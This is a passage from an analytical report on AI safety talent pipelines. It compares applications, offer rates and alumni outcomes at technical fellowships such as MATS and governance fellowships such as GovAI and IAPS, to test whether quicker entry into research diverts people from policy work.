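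Profile searches are also biased, because they find only people who keep a public profile. Clay found 218 people from MATS, while MATS says it has supported more than 500. Officials in security posts may be less inclined than researchers to publicize what they do, so these searches may miss some of the people who moved into government.

### Do researchers later move into governance?

Some of the people whom governance loses to research may come back later with technical knowledge. The more who do, the less diversion costs.

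Some people do move into governance work. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, mentions a former MATS participant who founded the Center for AI Policy, which was an advocacy organisation in Washington. But it is easy to overcount such moves. Joseph Bloom, whom MATS quotes on its website, leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Although this is a government job, Bloom works on technical questions such as interpretability, which counts as technical safety research when people are classified by the question they study. The headcount tables list 50 technical staff and 25 governance staff at the institute, so a researcher who takes a job there may well stay in the same field.

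The available figures suggest that few researchers move into governance soon after a fellowship. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were in alignment work. The other 22%, or about 16 people, covers governance, unrelated jobs, people without work, and work on making AI more capable, which three early alumni chose, two of them at Anthropic. Unless some respondents described governance jobs as work on alignment or control, at most 22% moved into governance, and the real share was probably much smaller.

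*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows a group who stayed on at MATS for further research. Within five months, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD, 6% were at technical safety organisations, 6% were building skills in industry and 17% had no job yet. None of these outcomes, which cover 84% of the group, is in governance. Most of the group had wanted to join a leading AI company. The retrospective found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded, but even those whose plan had failed mostly stayed in research or study.

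Another possible route is a second fellowship. In Clay's data, 15 of the 218 people from MATS, or 7%, went on to any other fellowship, technical or not. That puts a ceiling of 7% on the number who could have retrained through a governance fellowship. Clay also counted links between pairs of programmes, meaning people who had gone directly from one to the other in either direction:

| Programmes | Links |
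|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR (technical) | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp (technical) | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS (governance) | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA (technical) | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos (governance) | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| MATS and Talos (governance) | 4 |

People mostly moved between programmes in the same field. MATS and GovAI were the two largest programmes in the data, but the link between them isn't among Clay's ten strongest, the weakest of which had four people. The clearest crossover between research and policy was the four people who moved between MATS and Talos, a European programme that places people in policy jobs. Clay's links count moves in either direction, so some of those four may have gone from policy to research.

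Some alumni will have taken governance jobs without a second fellowship, but nobody has published a count of them. Counting them is harder because MATS has a policy and governance track. An alumnus of that track who joins a think tank hasn't moved from research to governance, so the programme would have to report its tracks separately.

Experience at MATS might well help someone move into policy work. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A policy employer might value all of these, though a mentor who works on interpretability probably knows more people at AI companies than on congressional committees.

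The figures also cover a short period. The 2024 survey reached people roughly six months to two and a half years after they finished. None of these results would show a researcher's move to a regulator after five years at an AI company. That may be the most valuable kind of move, since the regulator gets someone who knows how the company works.

If the 22% ceiling is right and applies to the 100 diverted people in the earlier example, 22 of them would return to governance within a couple of years and the other 78 would not. Because they originally leaned towards governance, they are probably more likely to move into it than a typical MATS fellow who never considered it. But a few years of research brings a salary, colleagues and a reputation that are hard to leave.

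Clay's profiles could be used to answer this better with little work. Someone would need to sort the 218 people from MATS by the track they took and the work they do now, then do so again in two or three years. That would show how many researchers move into governance and how long they take, but someone would still have to ask them whether they had wanted to work in governance from the start.

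## How do applications to technical and governance fellowships compare?

MATS offers the fairest comparison because people apply to its technical and governance tracks with the same form and on the same timetable. In the summer 2026 round, MATS told all applicants to expect decisions between mid-March and early April. About three-quarters of applicants chose no governance track.

### Who chose which track at MATS

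The figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which covers 2,203 people, with duplicate applications removed. It is one of 31 short analyses of how MATS selects its fellows, generated in May 2026. The analyses name no author and are on a separate website from MATS's. But they use anonymised application records, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey, and they recommend changes to the next round, so the author almost certainly works at or for MATS.

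The calculations below use only the tables because they are more reliable than the commentary around them. For example, according to the commentary, applicants to the theory and compute infrastructure tracks passed most stages at higher rates than empirical applicants. In the table, compute infrastructure applicants passed every stage at lower rates than empirical applicants.

Applicants could choose from five tracks. The empirical track is for people who run experiments on AI systems. The policy and strategy track and the technical governance track both cover governance. Technical governance applies technical knowledge to questions about rules, such as how to check that a company obeys them.

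| Track | Applicants who chose it | Share of all applicants | Offers | Offer rate | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 6.4% | 16 |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 5.2% | 19 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 3.8% | 26 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 5.4% | 19 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 2.2% | 46 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 100% | 126 | 5.7% | 17 |

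Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,683 (76%) chose the empirical track, and 107 of those (6.4%, or about one in 16) received an offer. In policy and strategy, 17 of 445 applicants received an offer, or one in 26. At the empirical track's rate, 28 of them would have received one.

The shares add up to well over 100% because applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked, and chose about 1.6 on average. The offers add up to 186 across the five tracks, although MATS made only 126, because a person who chose two tracks and received one offer is counted in both rows.

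MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that 584 people, or 27% of all applicants, chose policy and strategy, technical governance or both. The separate counts for the two options, 445 and 373, add up to 818, so 234 people must have chosen both. The other 1,619 applicants, or 73%, chose neither.

Many of the 584 were probably also open to technical work. Only 520 applicants left out the empirical track, so at least 64 of the 584 must have chosen it, and the number could be far higher. Choosing a track shows someone was willing to do that kind of work, but not that they preferred it.

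The same analysis gives two applicant counts for technical governance, about 250 in its introduction and 373 in its calculations. The 373 is more credible because it also appears in the table of tracks. If 250 were right, technical governance would have had about 13 applicants per place and would have been easier to get into than the empirical track. The figures for policy and strategy wouldn't change.

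### Were governance applicants less likely to get an offer?

The tracks overlap, so the offer rates in the table don't compare two separate groups of people. Working out how many different people received the 17 and 20 governance offers can bring us much closer to such a comparison.

At the last stage, mentors ranked the applicants they were willing to take, and everyone they ranked received either an offer or a place on the waiting list. They ranked 30 people who had chosen policy and strategy and 25 who had chosen technical governance. Sixteen people had chosen both tracks, so the total was 39.

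Of the 25 ranked people who had chosen technical governance, 20 got an offer and five went on the waiting list. At least 11 of the 16 who had chosen both tracks therefore got an offer. Between 11 and 16 people appear twice in the 37 governance offers, so the offers went to between 21 and 26 different people.

| | Applicants | Offers | Offer rate | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose at least one governance track | 584 | 21 to 26 | 3.6% to 4.5% | 22 to 28 |
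| Chose neither | 1,619 | 100 to 105 | 6.2% to 6.5% | 15 to 16 |

People who were open to governance did have a lower chance of getting into MATS, and double counting can't explain the difference.

Some of the 21 to 26 may have received their offer from a technical mentor. MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first and 18 joined one that wasn't on their list, often because they had never submitted a list. If some governance applicants received offers from technical streams, governance streams made even fewer offers than the table suggests.

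The lower offer rate could mean that the governance applicants were weaker, or that there were fewer places for them. The earlier stages give some support to the second explanation, because 45% of people who chose policy and strategy reached the last stage, compared with 38% for the empirical track. They fell behind only at the last stage, where 17 of 201 (8%) received an offer, compared with 107 of 638 (17%) for the empirical track.

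The waiting list supports the same conclusion. Of the 30 ranked people who had chosen policy and strategy, 13 (43%) did not get an offer, compared with 40 of 147 (27%) for the empirical track.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because MATS judges governance and empirical applicants by different criteria. It scores everyone on research skills, but it also scores governance applicants on analytical communication and empirical applicants on technical execution. MATS may have set a lower bar for governance applicants to reach the last stage.

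Empirical applicants may also have had more mentors to apply to. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that 82 people applied to more than 20 streams, and most of them were strong applicants on the empirical track. Mentors ranked 5.5% of the people who applied to one or two streams and 27% of those who applied to 11 to 15.

MATS attributes most of this to strong applicants applying more widely. Its statistical model supports that only weakly, since the number of streams has a larger coefficient (0.28) than the applicant's score (0.19). The score was also designed for empirical applicants, so it may be a poor measure of a policy applicant's strength. An applicant with 20 suitable streams may well have had a better chance than an equally strong policy applicant with three.

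### What the equal timetable rules out

The technical majority at MATS can't have come from technical research starting sooner, because every track had the same deadline and start date. A difference in pay during the fellowship probably doesn't explain it either. MATS is offering fellows on every track $6,400 a month for winter 2027, and summer fellows probably had a similar arrangement. Technical fellows get a larger computing budget, but they can't spend it on living expenses.

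Governance applicants were more likely to be rejected and have to try again, which arguably made their entry slower. But applicants chose their tracks by January, and MATS's analysis of the odds dates from May. They could have guessed from the list of mentors that policy places were scarce, but they couldn't have known how scarce.

Feedback time is harder to rule out, because a policy memo takes longer to test than an experiment even when both tracks share a calendar. But feedback on mathematical work can be as slow as feedback on policy research, and 687 people chose the theory track, more than the 584 who chose governance of either kind. Many of those 687 presumably chose the empirical track as well, but slow feedback evidently didn't stop them from considering theory.

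Self-selection is a more likely explanation for the majority. MATS is best known for technical research, so it attracts people who already want to do that and have the mathematical or programming skills for it. Someone who wanted to work for a Senate committee would have had little reason to apply. The 73% who chose no governance track is therefore a share of MATS applicants only, and the share among all newcomers to AI safety could be quite different.

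The applicants may also include people whom faster entry had already drawn away from government. For example, someone who wanted a post in Congress might have decided that Horizon's wait of nine months or more was too long and applied to MATS's empirical track instead. This person would look the same in the MATS figures as someone who had never considered government.

The MATS figures are thus good evidence against one version of the claim, that newcomers choose experiments over policy research because experiments start sooner. They are much weaker evidence about government posts, where the wait can be longer.

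MATS applicants rank the streams they would most like to join, so MATS could publish how many of the 584 put a governance stream first. That would distinguish people who preferred governance from those who added it to improve their chances. MATS could also ask the other 1,619 whether they had considered a government placement and what had put them off.

### Applications to other fellowships

GovAI attracts a very different group of applicants. It reports 18,000 applications in 2025 for 81 places on its three-month fellowships, or 222 per place. It ran three rounds that year, averaging about 6,000 applications each, nearly three times as many as MATS received for summer 2026.

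The exact ratio is uncertain. The director's note in the same annual report gives 74 fellows instead of 81, which would raise the figure to 243. GovAI also doesn't say whether the 18,000 includes applications to its other programmes. If it does, the 15 people on year-long research posts and the 16 who completed a part-time policy course should also be counted, and the figure falls to about 161. All three figures are many times higher than the 17 at MATS.

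The application figures don't show that governance is ten times as popular as technical research. GovAI counts applications, so a person who applied in all three rounds may count three times, while MATS's 2,203 are different people. A policy fellowship can appeal to graduates in law, economics, politics and many other subjects, most of whom couldn't make a serious application to run machine-learning experiments. Some of GovAI's 18,000 applications probably came from people with no particular interest in AI safety.

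MATS is also easier to get into than many technical fellowships. It made offers to 5.7% of applicants, whereas Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports acceptance rates below 3% for those fellowships.

Pivotal, a nine-week London fellowship for people who want research or policy careers in AI safety, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. The round that began in June 2026 had around 25 places, which implies roughly 800 applicants at that rate. Pivotal doesn't publish how many of them wanted to do technical research and how many wanted to work on policy.

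These numbers also depend on how much effort it takes to apply, so a programme that makes applying easier will look more crowded even if no more people want to work in the field. MATS's general application took one to two hours. Pivotal has shortened its main form, which now takes most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant.

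GovAI's figures are evidence against the idea that newcomers avoid policy research. Its summer 2026 fellowship had a shorter wait than any of the MATS rounds and far more applicants than it could take. If technical research is drawing people away from this part of governance work, many still apply. No programme has published data that would show whether technical research takes the best candidates.

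### How many governance places are there?

Across the field, technical research fellowships have far more places than governance ones. Zurek's estimates for 2026 are 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships and about 500 finishing governance fellowships. If these are right, governance has 17% to 20% of all fellows, and its 15 to 20 programmes train an average of 25 to 33 people each.

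These estimates are rough, and part of the gap may come from how people use the word "research". If the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows already include the 500 in governance, because many of those do policy research, then there are 1,500 to 2,000 technical fellows, which is still three to four times the number in governance.

The balance varies a good deal between programmes that cover both fields:

| Programme | Places or projects | In governance | Share in governance |
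|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 126 offers | At most 26 | At most 21% |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | More than 130 projects | About 45 | About a third |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 30 to 35 places | 16 to 24 | About two-thirds |

The MATS row assumes that governance streams made offers only to people who had chosen a governance track.

SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which newcomers work with a mentor for three months. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) lists about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 on policy and governance, 21 on security, 18 on interpretability, and some smaller groups. The groups add up to 166, so some projects must belong to more than one. About a third of the projects that spring were in governance, so the programme isn't purely technical, though its strongest link in Clay's data on moves between fellowships is with MATS.

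ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, with separate streams for technical safety, governance and technical governance. Each stream usually takes 8 to 12 people, all three start on the same date, and ERA pays every fellow £10,000. These similarities would make ERA's applications an even better test than MATS's, where people may have chosen the empirical track because it had so many mentors. A large technical majority among ERA's applicants would be harder to explain by the size of the streams. ERA hasn't published the number of applicants to each stream.

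GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026, which would be around a fifth of all governance fellows if Zurek's guess is right. The governance total therefore depends heavily on a few large programmes.

The imbalance in places could draw people into technical research even if both fields were equally quick to enter. Suppose a newcomer likes both kinds of work equally and applies wherever there are openings. With four or five technical places for every governance one, this person will send more applications to technical programmes and will probably end up in one. Governance loses a candidate, but this isn't diversion, because the same thing would happen if entry and feedback times were equal. The remedy would be to add governance places rather than to hire people faster.

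Clay found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, of which only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. Zurek counted 15 to 20 governance programmes. Both counts can be right, because Clay separated research from all other work, while Zurek separated governance from technical work. A fellow who writes about chip export controls at a think tank is a researcher in Clay's count and a governance fellow in Zurek's, so Clay's count doesn't show that governance has even fewer openings.

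Both counts can therefore be right. Governance has a reasonable number of fellowships, but many offer policy research, and only a few prepare people to advise a minister or lobby a legislature. Someone who wants to advise or lobby has fewer fellowships to apply to than Zurek's total includes.

Clay's 2025 count also predates some newer options. In summer 2026, GovAI added a track for people with experience in areas such as communications, policy and advocacy. Its fellows work on projects other than traditional research, some of them proposed by organisations including the UK AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. IAPS is offering a similar track in spring 2027, with hands-on policy work in place of a single research output. Neither organisation has published how many places its track has.

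### Why would a crowded programme leave places empty?

A few governance programmes had unfilled places even though many people apply. Zurek suggests that they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements.

A programme can attract many applicants but want few of them. MATS reviewed 423 applicants against its policy and governance criteria and gave 91 of them low marks for research skills. Mentors ranked none of those 91. They still count towards the number of applicants per place, although they weren't serious competition for other applicants.

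Selection is also imprecise, so programmes may turn away people who could have done the work. In pairs of policy and strategy applicants where MATS's mentors ranked only one, MATS's score puts the ranked applicant higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the empirical score is about 82%. Because the policy group has only 30 ranked people, the 71% could be anywhere from 58% to 81%. A writing test that 82 governance applicants took did hardly better than guessing, at 53%.

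These percentages measure how well the scores match the mentors' choices, and mentors can be wrong too. But a programme that relies on such scores could easily reject someone who deserved a place and leave that place empty.

Zurek reports that many technical research fellowships, like governance ones, tend to accept fewer people than they have room for. Empty governance places are therefore not good evidence that technical research is drawing people away. If technical research were taking people from governance, you would expect it to fill its own places first. High standards and imperfect selection are a simpler explanation for the empty places in both fields.

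Diversion could still do harm, because a programme short of good applicants can't replace the ones it loses. Zurek doesn't say how many places stayed empty, but if four governance programmes each had five empty places, the total would be 20, or 4% of the 500 fellows. Only 20 suitable people would have to choose technical research for its faster entry to cause that shortage, and a loss that small wouldn't show in any of the application figures.

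The empty places are also hard to reconcile with the waiting list at MATS, where mentors were willing to take up to 13 more people who had chosen policy and strategy. SPAR also tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small.

So some programmes are rejecting people they would have liked to take while others can't fill their places. Zurek suggests that programmes share the applications of promising candidates they have turned down, or let such candidates from other programmes go straight to interview. If the people on MATS's policy waiting list met the standards of programmes with room, this could fill some governance places within one recruiting season without drawing anyone out of technical research.

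## How much have applications to AI policy programmes risen since 2023, and what does the rise show?

GovAI's three-month fellowships attracted 670 applications in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. Applications were already growing before 2023. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports a more than 100-fold increase over three years, which implies fewer than 97 applications in 2021.

Other AI policy programmes publish much less application data. Horizon reports that applications across its programmes more than tripled in 2025 but gives no total. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, calls its latest recruitment round its "most competitive one yet" in *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, but gives no number. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) recalls competing with "thousands of applicants" for one of 20 places in the spring 2025 round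 of Talos, the European programme. Talos Network says it trains about 50 fellows a year but doesn't give the number of applicants.

Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,600 applicants for 29 places at IAPS in 2025. The site's automated check confirmed the 29 fellows from a list of their profiles but found nothing there about applicants. The table omits the applicant figure because nobody has traced it to IAPS.

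| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 670 applications, 24 places | 9,700 applications, 36 places | 18,000 applications, 81 places | About 100 places planned |
| Horizon | – | – | Applications more than tripled, 27 places | – |
| IAPS | Not yet running | 12 places | 29 places | 28 places |
| TechCongress | – | – | "Most competitive" round, 14 places | – |
| Talos | – | – | "Thousands" for 20 places in spring | – |

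GovAI had 28 applications per place in 2023 and 269 in 2024. In 2025 applications nearly doubled, but GovAI more than doubled its places, so the ratio fell to 222.

### How many people are behind the applications?

GovAI reports the number of applicants for 2024 but the number of applications for 2025. Either total may include the same person more than once.

The number of people applying to GovAI probably rose between 2024 and 2025, but the application totals alone don't prove it, because one person could apply in several rounds. GovAI ran two rounds in 2024, so that year's 9,700 applications could have come from anywhere between 4,850 and 9,700 people. It ran three in 2025, so the 18,000 applications could have come from between 6,000 and 18,000 people. The number of people could therefore have fallen by more than a third, nearly quadrupled, or changed by any amount in between.

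The rise from 2023 to 2024 is much more certain than the later one. At most 670 people applied in 2023 and at least 4,850 in 2024, so the number of people applying grew at least sevenfold, regardless of how many applied twice.

Adding up the totals of several programmes would inflate the count further. If 1,000 people each applied to one programme, and two years later 1,500 people each applied to IAPS, Horizon and two GovAI rounds, the total would rise from 1,000 applications to 6,000. There would be six times as many applications from only one and a half times as many people.

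New programmes have a similar effect. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 applications for its fellowship one year, then 1,500 the next year plus 1,600 for a new course. Its total has more than tripled, although applications to the fellowship have risen by only half. New programmes may explain part of Horizon's tripling, because that figure covers several programmes.

### Did technical programmes grow as fast?

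MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications in five successive rounds as 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. The last of these was the summer 2026 round, in which about three-quarters of applicants chose no governance track. Before 2026 MATS ran two rounds a year, so the first two rounds can be set against GovAI's 2024 and the next two against its 2025:

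| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, all rounds | 9,700 | 18,000 | 86% |
| GovAI, average per round | 4,850 | 6,000 | 24% |
| MATS, both rounds | 2,062 | 2,750 | 33% |
| MATS, average per round | 1,031 | 1,375 | 33% |

Total applications to GovAI grew more than twice as fast as those to MATS, though applications per round grew slightly faster at MATS. Most of GovAI's growth in 2025 came with its third round, its first in Washington.

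Applications to MATS rose by 52% between summer 2025 and summer 2026. Some of the rise may come from a change in procedure. Summer 2026 was the first round with a central review of applications, whereas each research group had previously reviewed its own. The change may have encouraged people who wouldn't have known which group to approach.

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. Its first four rounds produced about 157 alumni, which suggests an average of about 39 people per round. If summer 2022 was typical of those rounds, a 33% rate implies about 120 applicants. By summer 2025 MATS was taking about 100 people, so a 4.3% rate implies more than 2,300 applicants, roughly 20 times as many.

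The 4.3% is a share of everyone who finished the first stage of the application. Among people who completed every stage that summer, about 7% got in, which fits the 1,454 completed applications. The 7% is the closer match for comparison with summer 2026, when MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants. By that measure, MATS had become harder to enter, although a comparison with the 4.3% would suggest it had become easier.

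Applications in both fields have therefore risen greatly. GovAI's rose 14-fold in a single year. No one-year rise that large is known at MATS, but its published counts start only in 2024, probably after most of the growth implied by its acceptance rate.

### Why did applications rise?

GovAI's places rose only from 24 to 36 in 2024, too few to explain its jump in applications that year. Public events are a likelier cause. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes a year in which Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, the US president issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union prepared to pass its AI Act. GovAI was also seeing more AI governance job openings than ever before. By early 2024, a lawyer or civil servant who had never considered a career in AI would have had good reason to look into one.

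Advertising probably contributed too. In August 2024, Opportunity Desk, a site that lists scholarships and competitions from around the world, advertised GovAI's next round in *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2024). The post appeared in the site's Africa section, with the stipend in its headline. Opportunities for Africans listed the 2026 IAPS fellowship in much the same way. Readers of these sites are looking for funded opportunities of any kind, and many would apply just as readily for a fellowship in public health.

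Nobody outside GovAI knows how many applicants came this way. If such sites had sent 8,000 of the 9,700 applicants in 2024 and none of the 670 in 2023, the remaining 1,700 would still be two and a half times the 2023 total. Advertising could therefore explain most of the increase but not all of it.

Programmes outside AI safety attract similar numbers of applicants. Tech Policy Press, an outlet that covers technology and democracy, received more than 2,200 applications for 10 fellowships in 2026, or about 220 per place, almost the same as GovAI. Its fellows mostly write reporting and opinion. INSAIT (2025), a computer science institute in Bulgaria, chose 10 undergraduates for a summer of research from more than 4,000 applicants in over 150 countries, or over 400 per place. A funded programme that advertises worldwide can expect thousands of applications for either technical or policy work,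 so GovAI's ratio is weak evidence of unusual interest in AI governance.

Applying has also become easier, because anyone with a chatbot can now draft a personal statement in minutes and adapt it for several programmes. That would raise application totals in every field, and it may have raised them most where the form consists mainly of written answers.

Public concern about AI rose again in September 2026, but most of that autumn's application rounds closed too early to reflect it. The deadline for GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* was 12 July, Horizon's was 30 August and MATS's was 6 September. The exception is IAPS, which held an information session for applicants on 10 September, but it hasn't said how many people applied. Even a large increase in applications would be hard to interpret, because IAPS also raised the number of places to as many as 45 and added the track for hands-on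 policy work.

### What does the rise say about diversion?

The rise in applications shows that slow entry has not left policy research programmes short of applicants, so one simple version of the complaint about slow entry is wrong there. It is probably wrong for government placements too, since applications to Horizon more than tripled despite its long wait.

The evidence from Horizon would be stronger if it covered the fellowship alone. Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, a virtual programme from September to May. A notice from the University of Wisconsin's La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), lists suitable applicants, including final-year students looking for a first job and professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research. It recommends the Horizon Fellowship instead for anyone who mainly wants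 a full-time placement of one or two years. If programmes like the accelerator produced much of the growth, the tripling is weaker evidence of how many people will wait most of a year for a government post.

None of this rules out diversion, because applications, like staff numbers, can rise steeply and still be lower than they would have been without it.

A rise in applications is the wrong kind of evidence for whether faster entry into AI safety research draws people away from governance work, because the speed of entry into each field hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, more people came to care about AI, more had heard of the programmes, and more programmes opened. Those changes would have raised applications to both fields whether or not speed influences anyone's choice.

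GovAI's third round in 2025 is the closest example of a change in how quickly people can enter. An extra round shortens the wait until the next deadline, especially for someone GovAI has just rejected. If speed matters a lot, more rounds should bring in people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and total applications rose by 86%. But the new round was in Washington, so it also opened the fellowship to people who wanted a career in US policy and couldn't or wouldn't move to Britain. GovAI would have had to add the third round in London to separate the two effects.

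### Who are the new applicants?

Applications to policy programmes could rise tenfold even while the smaller group of people who could do either kind of work moved steadily into research. This could happen if most of the extra applicants were people like a diplomat with ten years' service, who was never likely to become an interpretability researcher, however quickly MATS could have taken them on.

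GovAI noticed in 2024 that more of its applicants were mid- to late-career professionals hoping to move into AI governance from adjacent fields, but it didn't publish their share of the total.

The people whom programmes select give some idea of the mix of applicants. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* has short biographies of 28 fellows, 10 of them senior. At least 12 had worked for a government, a legislature or the armed forces. These included a US Marine Corps pilot, a British diplomat who had been posted to Hong Kong and Zimbabwe, and an official who helped set up Australia's AI safety institute. Others came from law, venture capital, software engineering and philosophy.

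At least five of the 28 had already taken part in a programme on AI safety or governance. Two had done MATS, one GovAI, one a seminar on alignment and one a research fellowship at an alignment group in Massachusetts. Two of the five, the diplomat and a former national security official, had also had government careers.

IAPS counts government experience as a strong plus, so its fellows have probably done more government work than its applicants overall. Even so, the fellows' biographies are evidence against the idea that policy programmes recruit mainly from the AI safety community and compete with MATS for the same people.

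A few people move between AI safety research and governance work. Severin Field wrote a master's thesis on interpretability, worked as an engineer at Intel and completed MATS before joining IAPS, where Field contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI. This move was towards governance, and perhaps it corrected an earlier diversion, if faster entry had drawn Field into research.

Experienced people have been turning to technical research too. The share of MATS applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over the first four of the five rounds. The recorded share fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the education levels for that round add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a changed question probably explain much of the drop. MATS describes the five rounds as a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications, but the first four rounds contradict this.

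### Government posts or policy research?

Nearly all the applications with a published count are for policy research. GovAI's totals can't show how many applicants would rather have worked in a government ministry, though some surely saw the fellowship as a step towards doing so.

Of the 12 people in the first group of IAPS fellows, who finished in 2024, seven took jobs or fellowships at think tanks and nonprofits, according to IAPS, including three at The Future Society and one at RAND. One returned to their job at the US cybersecurity agency, and another planned to look for a job in British AI policy. When IAPS described their next steps, none had moved into government from outside it. Twelve people are too few to generalise from, and those who wanted a government post may have been waiting for one.

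TechCongress offers a clearer view of people who want to work in government. Most of its 14 fellows for 2025 came from technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Instagram, and all of them were going to congressional offices. Those from technology companies left jobs in which they could write code and see within the day whether it worked, which is some evidence that the slow feedback of legislative work doesn't put everyone off. But the fellowship is for technologists who have already decided to try Congress, and many of these fellows were more interested in data privacy or government software than in the dangers of advanced AI.

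Talos Network gives its best fellows six-month paid placements, and the hosts it names are mostly think tanks and other nonprofits. It wants to place more fellows in government institutions, but says some can't accept staff funded entirely by one American donor, which is where most of Talos's budget has come from. Talos makes this point in an appeal for new donors, so it has a reason to stress it. If Talos is right, more applicants wouldn't fill those posts unless someone else agreed to fund them.

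## What do career advisers and employers report?

Career advisers meet people who are still choosing a field, and employers see who applies, so either could notice people leaving governance for research because research is quicker to enter. 80,000 Hours has written a great deal about both fields, and in 2024 it ranked one above the other for reasons unrelated to speed of entry.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the two fields

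In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths and put technical safety research second. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives nine reasons, including a large increase in governance jobs, industry lobbying against regulation, and the need for rules to make companies use whatever safety methods researchers find.

One of the nine was an observation about people's choices. 80,000 Hours knew of many people with technical talent and good track records who were going into governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. That is the opposite of being drawn away from governance, but these people were already established, and 80,000 Hours didn't say how many there were.

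80,000 Hours has since dropped the numbered ranking. Its *Top career paths* lists more than 20 unnumbered paths and labels six of them "key bottleneck". Technical governance has the label, but technical safety research, congressional staffing and AI policy in the US government don't. So 80,000 Hours now puts the most emphasis on people who can work across technical safety and governance.

### Where speed comes into the advice

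In *AI safety in national security*, a career review from late 2026, 80,000 Hours warns that "entry is slow" for this kind of governance work. In its review of US government careers, it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It also tells readers that they may never know whether a policy they helped to enact did any good.

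These warnings are similar to the claim about entry and feedback, but they are advice, and 80,000 Hours doesn't report that any reader chose research because of them. A long path to influence also doesn't imply slow entry, since a junior official could start within three months and then wait ten years for a senior post.

The advice does point to a delay in starting AI work that the fellowship calendars don't show. Most entry-level policy jobs don't focus on AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026). Suppose two people apply in January and start in June, one at MATS and the other as an intern in a Senate office. The MATS fellow works on AI safety from the first day, while the intern probably spends much of the time answering phones. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer in Congress can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.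 Someone impatient to work on AI could reasonably see research as the quicker option.

80,000 Hours considers how long a route takes mainly when comparing routes within governance. For example, it advises people to avoid long prerequisites such as PhDs, especially if they expect the key decisions on AI to come within a few years.

80,000 Hours has observed that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. If that's right, some newcomers could be choosing research because they overestimate the wait, and better information would lead some of them to choose policy instead, without any change in hiring. They may also overestimate the requirements. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, many jobs need less technical expertise than people often assume, and even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be highly valued in Washington.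 80,000 Hours gives no figures for either mistake, and it wants more people to enter AI policy, which gives it some motive to believe that the obstacles are smaller than they look.

### What advisers have seen people choose

Fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for AI safety and running the programmes they need) is a useful comparison. It tends to produce fast, concrete feedback, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, because organisers can survey the people they reach and improve the next version. It also requires no particular experience or credentials. If quick feedback strongly attracted people, you would expect fieldbuilding to have plenty of good candidates.

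Employers report plenty of interest in policy work but a shortage of people to run programs. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship. 80,000 Hours finds that most people with the right skills for this kind of job gravitate towards research or policy.

Fieldbuilding has few obvious entry points, which is one of its main drawbacks. 80,000 Hours thinks research and policy both have reliable ones, such as MATS and SPAR for research and Horizon and IAPS for policy. Fast feedback evidently doesn't make up for the lack of obvious entry points, though the comparison is imperfect because fieldbuilding also pays less than technical work and looks weaker on a CV outside AI safety.

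Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, has seen a similar pattern in its Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains students to build such groups. Most participants have gone on to pursue research, although their experience suits them to fieldbuilding. In the review of posts on hiring, Zurek attributes student organisers' preference for research to their computing degrees and the better pay in technical jobs. Both reasons would apply just as much if people could enter research and governance jobs equally quickly.

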